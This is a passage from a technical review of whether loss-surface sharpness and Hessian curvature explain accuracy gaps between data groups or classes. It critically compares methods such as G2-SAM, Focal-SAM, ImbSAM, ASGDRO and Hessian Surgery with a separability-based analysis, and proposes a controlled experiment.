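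The method's main ablation uses FairFace, a set of face photographs in which the network predicts gender and the 14 groups combine gender with ethnicity. Removing the sharpness penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.6 to 90.6 percent. Ordinary training reached 93.0 percent, so most of the penalty's benefit came from offsetting the harm done by concentrating on the worst groups. This makes the ablation weaker evidence for flatness than the 3-point drop alone would be. When Ji and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen groups instead of the worst ones, the result was 92.5 percent.

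Another comparison on Waterbirds suggests that flatness can help a group even if it is not specific to that group. On this dataset, G2-SAM ends by retraining the last layer. Ji and colleagues also retrained the last layer on group-balanced data after training with other methods. Plain SAM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.8 percent, slightly better than G2-SAM, while ordinary training reached 89.5 percent and GDRO 89.9 percent. This fits Springer and colleagues' earlier finding that SAM improves the features available to a retrained last layer.

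The two studies also found opposite effects for adaptive SAM on Waterbirds. It raised worst-group accuracy by 8.7 points in Kim, Lim and Song's comparison and lowered it by 13.9 points in Ji and colleagues'. Differences in training settings can therefore change accuracy by far more than the half-point that separates the best methods. Ji and colleagues illustrate the loss surfaces of their networks but do not report group eigenvalues, so we can't tell from their results whether sharpness is responsible.

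### Choosing how much to flatten each class

When classes have very unequal sizes, SAM mostly flattens the loss for the common ones, which is why it helped rare classes only in combination with reweighting. In *Focal-SAM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare three ways to control this, including two earlier methods, ImbSAM and CC-SAM. ImbSAM applies SAM only to the rare classes. On the imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it lowered the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace for the rare classes but raised both for the common ones, so flattening one group's loss can sharpen another's. CC-SAM takes a separate uphill step in the loss for each class. It flattened the loss better for both rare and common classes, but training took between 2 and 15 times as long as with SAM.

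Focal-SAM makes one uphill move and multiplies the rise in each class's loss by $(1-\pi_i)^\gamma$, where $\pi_i$ is the class's share of the training data. When $\gamma$ is zero, all examples count equally, and larger values shift the emphasis towards rare classes. If $\gamma$ is 2, a class with 40 percent of the data has a multiplier of 0.36, and a class with 0.4 percent has a multiplier of 0.99. But Li, Xu and colleagues divide each class's summed loss by the size of the whole dataset, so the common class still has about 36 times the weight of the rare one, down from 100 times when $\gamma$ is zero. Giving these two classes equal weight would require a $\gamma$ of about 9. Loss functions that favour rare classes can reduce the imbalance further. Training with Focal-SAM takes 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as with SAM.

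ImbSAM is useful evidence because it moves the curvatures of two groups in opposite directions. Li, Xu and colleagues find that combining it with widely used rebalancing methods often leads to poor accuracy on the common classes, as one would expect if higher curvature hurt them. But ImbSAM also changes how much training emphasises each group, which could affect accuracy independently of curvature.

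### When the examples within a group change

Kim, Lim and Song suggest why flatness might help with new kinds of example. Suppose both the beak and the feet identify a waterbird. A network trained with GDRO can reach a low loss on every group by learning only the feet, and it will then fail on a bird whose feet are under water. They argue that flatness encourages a network to learn both features. Their illustration assumes that the loss is flat in the direction of a feature's weight when the network has learned that feature well, so it does not prove that flatness causes the learning.

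To test this idea, they built a version of MNIST in which both the colour and the shape of a digit determine its class. A white box in the corner matched the class in 95 percent of the training images but 5 percent of the test images. They then removed the colour from the test images, which changes the examples within every group. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape with misleading box | Shape alone |
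|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| Adaptive SAM | 34.8 | 57.1 |
| GDRO | 57.5 | 61.4 |
| ASGDRO | 66.6 | 69.2 |

Adding flatness to GDRO improved accuracy by 9.1 and 7.7 points, a much larger gain than on Waterbirds. Adding it to ordinary training had almost no effect. These results support the argument, though ASGDRO's standard deviations were about 6 points and the dataset is artificial.

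On DomainBed, too, flatness contributed more when the examples changed than when only the groups' shares did. Kim, Lim and Song started from a version of CLIP that adjusts its text prompts to each domain, with an average accuracy of 75.8 percent over four datasets. Adding GDRO changed this to 75.6 percent, while adding ASGDRO raised it to 77.5 percent. Li, Xu and colleagues report that Focal-SAM improved the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP models on shifted test sets by about 0.5 to 4.3 percent. But these are average accuracies, which can rise without the gap between groups shrinking, and neither result links the gain to a group's measured curvature.

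Jiang and colleagues measured differences between groups after a real shift. They trained networks on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested them on data from a later year or another state. The baseline penalised differences between men's and women's average predictions on the training data. The full method added a penalty on weight changes, so comparing the two shows the effect of that penalty. Equal opportunity is the difference between men and women in how often the network correctly identifies people who earn more than $50,000.

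| Shift | Method | Accuracy (%) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | Baseline | 77.7 | 2.27 |
| 2016 to 2018 | With penalty on weight changes | 77.5 | 1.49 |
| Michigan to California | Baseline | 75.5 | 2.17 |
| Michigan to California | With penalty on weight changes | 74.6 | 1.30 |

The penalty reduced the gap by 34 and 40 percent and slightly lowered accuracy. On a second task, predicting employment in California with a network trained on data from Michigan, it did not reduce the gap. The results are encouraging for methods that use weight changes to prepare for a shift, but they are not evidence about the Hessian, because the penalty does not include it.

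Jiang and colleagues' main measure, demographic parity, is even less informative about robustness because it ignores the correct labels. Suppose half of the men and half of the women earn more than $50,000. A network that is right about every man and wrong about every woman predicts high earnings for half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity perfectly despite an accuracy gap of 100 percentage points.

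### Moving trained weights along steep directions

Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, use curvature in a different way. They do not try to flatten anything. They take a finished classifier and move its weights along the Hessian's top eigenvectors to raise accuracy on the weakest classes. The method repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the top eigenvectors from a small batch of images.
2. Move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along each eigenvector and record how every class's accuracy changes.
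3. Find the short combination of moves that should help the weak classes most, while costing each strong class no more than 1 point.
4. Apply the combination, and undo it if the accuracies become more uneven or any class loses more than 7 points.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 started with 68.6 percent accuracy on cats and 69.0 percent on dogs. After eight accepted rounds, accuracy rose by 7.5 points on cats and 5.9 on dogs but fell by 6.5 on horses. Overall accuracy fell from 84.9 to 84.7 percent, while the standard deviation across classes dropped from 8.6 to 5.5 points, so the method mostly transferred accuracy from strong classes to weak ones.

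The results confirm that steep directions matter for class accuracy when the weights change. Moving the weights 0.02 along the steepest direction, which has an eigenvalue of about 829, adds about 0.17 to the loss through curvature, compared with about 0.000003 along a typical flat direction. When Vigna and Bontemps moved the weights a total distance of 2 in directions perpendicular to the top eigenvectors, each class's accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

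But curvature does not determine which class loses accuracy. Moving the weights one way along the steepest direction improved accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and reduced it on planes and horses. The second step measures this effect with a first derivative of accuracy, which changes sign when the weights move the opposite way, while the curvature stays the same. Predicting which group pruning will hurt therefore requires knowing the direction in which pruning moves the weights, as well as each group's eigenvalues.

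A follow-up experiment by Vigna and Bontemps casts doubt on their suggestion that the information separating the classes is concentrated in nine directions out of more than 23 million. They fine-tuned the adjusted network while removing any part of the update along the top eigenvectors, which they recomputed every epoch. Accuracy on cats still fell by 5.1 points, which they attribute to the eigenvectors rotating within an epoch. Without the restriction, fine-tuning returned the spread across classes almost exactly to where it had started.

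The method was much less effective on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the spread by 1.6 percent using 45 of the expected 99 steep directions. It worked better on photographs of skin lesions, which fall into eight very unequal classes. After ordinary training, it reduced the standard deviation from 23.6 to 19.6 points and raised the average class accuracy from 43.2 to 50.3 percent. Some of these classes have very few test images. For example, accuracy on vascular lesions rose from 10.5 to 26.3 percent, which matches a change from two to five correct images out of 19. None of the experiments tested the adjusted networks on shifted data.

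### How separable the groups are

A competing approach examines the network's internal features rather than the loss surface. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) study when a group's accuracy depends on its share of the training data. They fine-tuned each model on 11 datasets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and fitted a line to the group's accuracy or loss. The slope measures how sensitive the group is to its share.

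For some groups, a model's performance barely depended on their share of the training data. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether it had trained only on old patients or on none. A skin lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source. The usual explanations did not predict these differences consistently. Some groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the model did badly, gained almost nothing from a larger share.

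Alloula and colleagues instead measured how far apart two groups lie in the features entering the last layer, considering each label separately. Their measure, the total variation distance, is 0 when the groups' features have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, and two models share the same features but have different last layers. The theorem then states that

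$$|A'_a-A''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|A'-A''| ,$$

where $A'$ and $A''$ are the models' overall accuracies and $A'_a$ and $A''_a$ are their accuracies on group $a$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the overall accuracies are equal, changing the last layer can change a group's accuracy by at most 4 points.

The inequality needs a further condition, because label rates can differ between groups. Suppose the features carry no information about the label, and label 1 applies to 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another of the same size. A model trained on the first group always predicts 1, and a model trained on the second always predicts 0. Both have an overall accuracy of 50 percent and $\varepsilon$ is zero, yet on the first group the first model is 90 percent accurate and the second is 10 percent accurate. The theorem holds if the groups have equal label rates, or if accuracy means the average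 of the accuracies on the two labels, which Alloula and colleagues plot for their real datasets.

The measured correlation between separation and sensitivity is fairly strong. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 across datasets and training methods when all the weights could change, and from 0.60 to 0.95 for two large radiology models. In those models, balancing the training data by imaging procedure or camera view raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

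In a controlled test, a network classified red and green digits as odd or even. The two colour groups overlapped in the network's features, and changing their shares of the data made little difference to accuracy. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as the colour groups, and accuracy on each set dropped sharply as its share fell. Both pairs of groups had the same label rates and the same original accuracy. Alloula and colleagues also trained a model with a penalty on separation, which reduced separation by about 13 percent and the average slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This is consistent with a causal effect, but the slope was already tiny.

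Separability predicts how much retraining with different group shares would change a group's accuracy, but it does not directly predict which group has the lowest accuracy. A group can overlap completely with the others and still have poor accuracy, for example if its labels are noisier. In that case, collecting more of its data may not help.

Separability and curvature are also related. In a last layer trained with cross-entropy on two labels, the curvature that one example contributes in any direction is $p(1-p)$ times the squared component of its feature vector $h$ in that direction. If $h$ has length at most $R$, this contribution is between 0 and $R^2/4$. The top eigenvalues of two groups for the last layer can therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon R^2/4$ if the groups have equal label rates and a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. Groups that overlap in the features must have similar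 curvature in that layer, although groups that are far apart may also have equal curvature. A correlation between curvature and sensitivity could thus arise because both depend on separation. Alloula and colleagues did not measure curvature, so we cannot tell from their results whether separability or curvature is the better predictor.

### Holding loss and margin fixed

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of curvature, which would require changing a group's curvature while keeping its loss and margins the same. GDRO lowers the minority's loss along with its curvature, equalising the groups' losses changes their margins, and Hessian Surgery changes class accuracy directly.

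The earlier network with a separate hidden unit for each group shows that this is possible. In the table, each group's loss is $(uv-1)^2$, and only group B's unit is rescaled.

| Group | Weights $(u,v)$ | Loss | Top eigenvalue | Average loss rise with weight noise of 0.01 | Loss rise with inputs 10 percent larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| B | (10, 0.1) | 0 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

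The groups have the same outputs and the same loss, so the fiftyfold difference under weight noise comes from curvature alone. When the data change, performance drops by exactly the same amount in each group. The difference in curvature comes from rescaling, so the groups would also be equally robust to noise proportional to each weight.

For a realistic classifier, researchers could copy one trained network several times, as in the branching experiment with two learning rates. They would then train each copy further with one penalty that keeps the logits of all the original examples fixed and a second term that raises or lowers the adaptive sharpness of one chosen group. Fixed logits mean fixed losses, margins and values of $p(1-p)$, so the group's curvature could change only through the way its logits respond to the weights. The network would need several trainable layers, because in a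 linear model that response is just the input.

The copies should also have the same loss and margins on new examples of each group drawn from the original source. Otherwise, a difference in ordinary generalization could look like a difference in robustness. Changing only each group's share of the test data would then be a useful check, since it should affect all the copies equally. Each group, including the largest, should be the target in some of the copies, so that curvature does not always rise in the group that is already weakest.

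The researchers would then prune every copy by the same amount and, separately, test the unpruned copies on photographs from a new camera. If raising a group's curvature makes it lose more accuracy after pruning but not on the new photographs, curvature helps explain only the gaps caused by changes in the weights. If whichever group has its curvature raised also loses more accuracy on the new photographs, that would be direct evidence that curvature contributes to gaps under distribution shift. Measuring how separable the groups are in each copy would show whether the extra drop in accuracy follows curvature or a change in the features.
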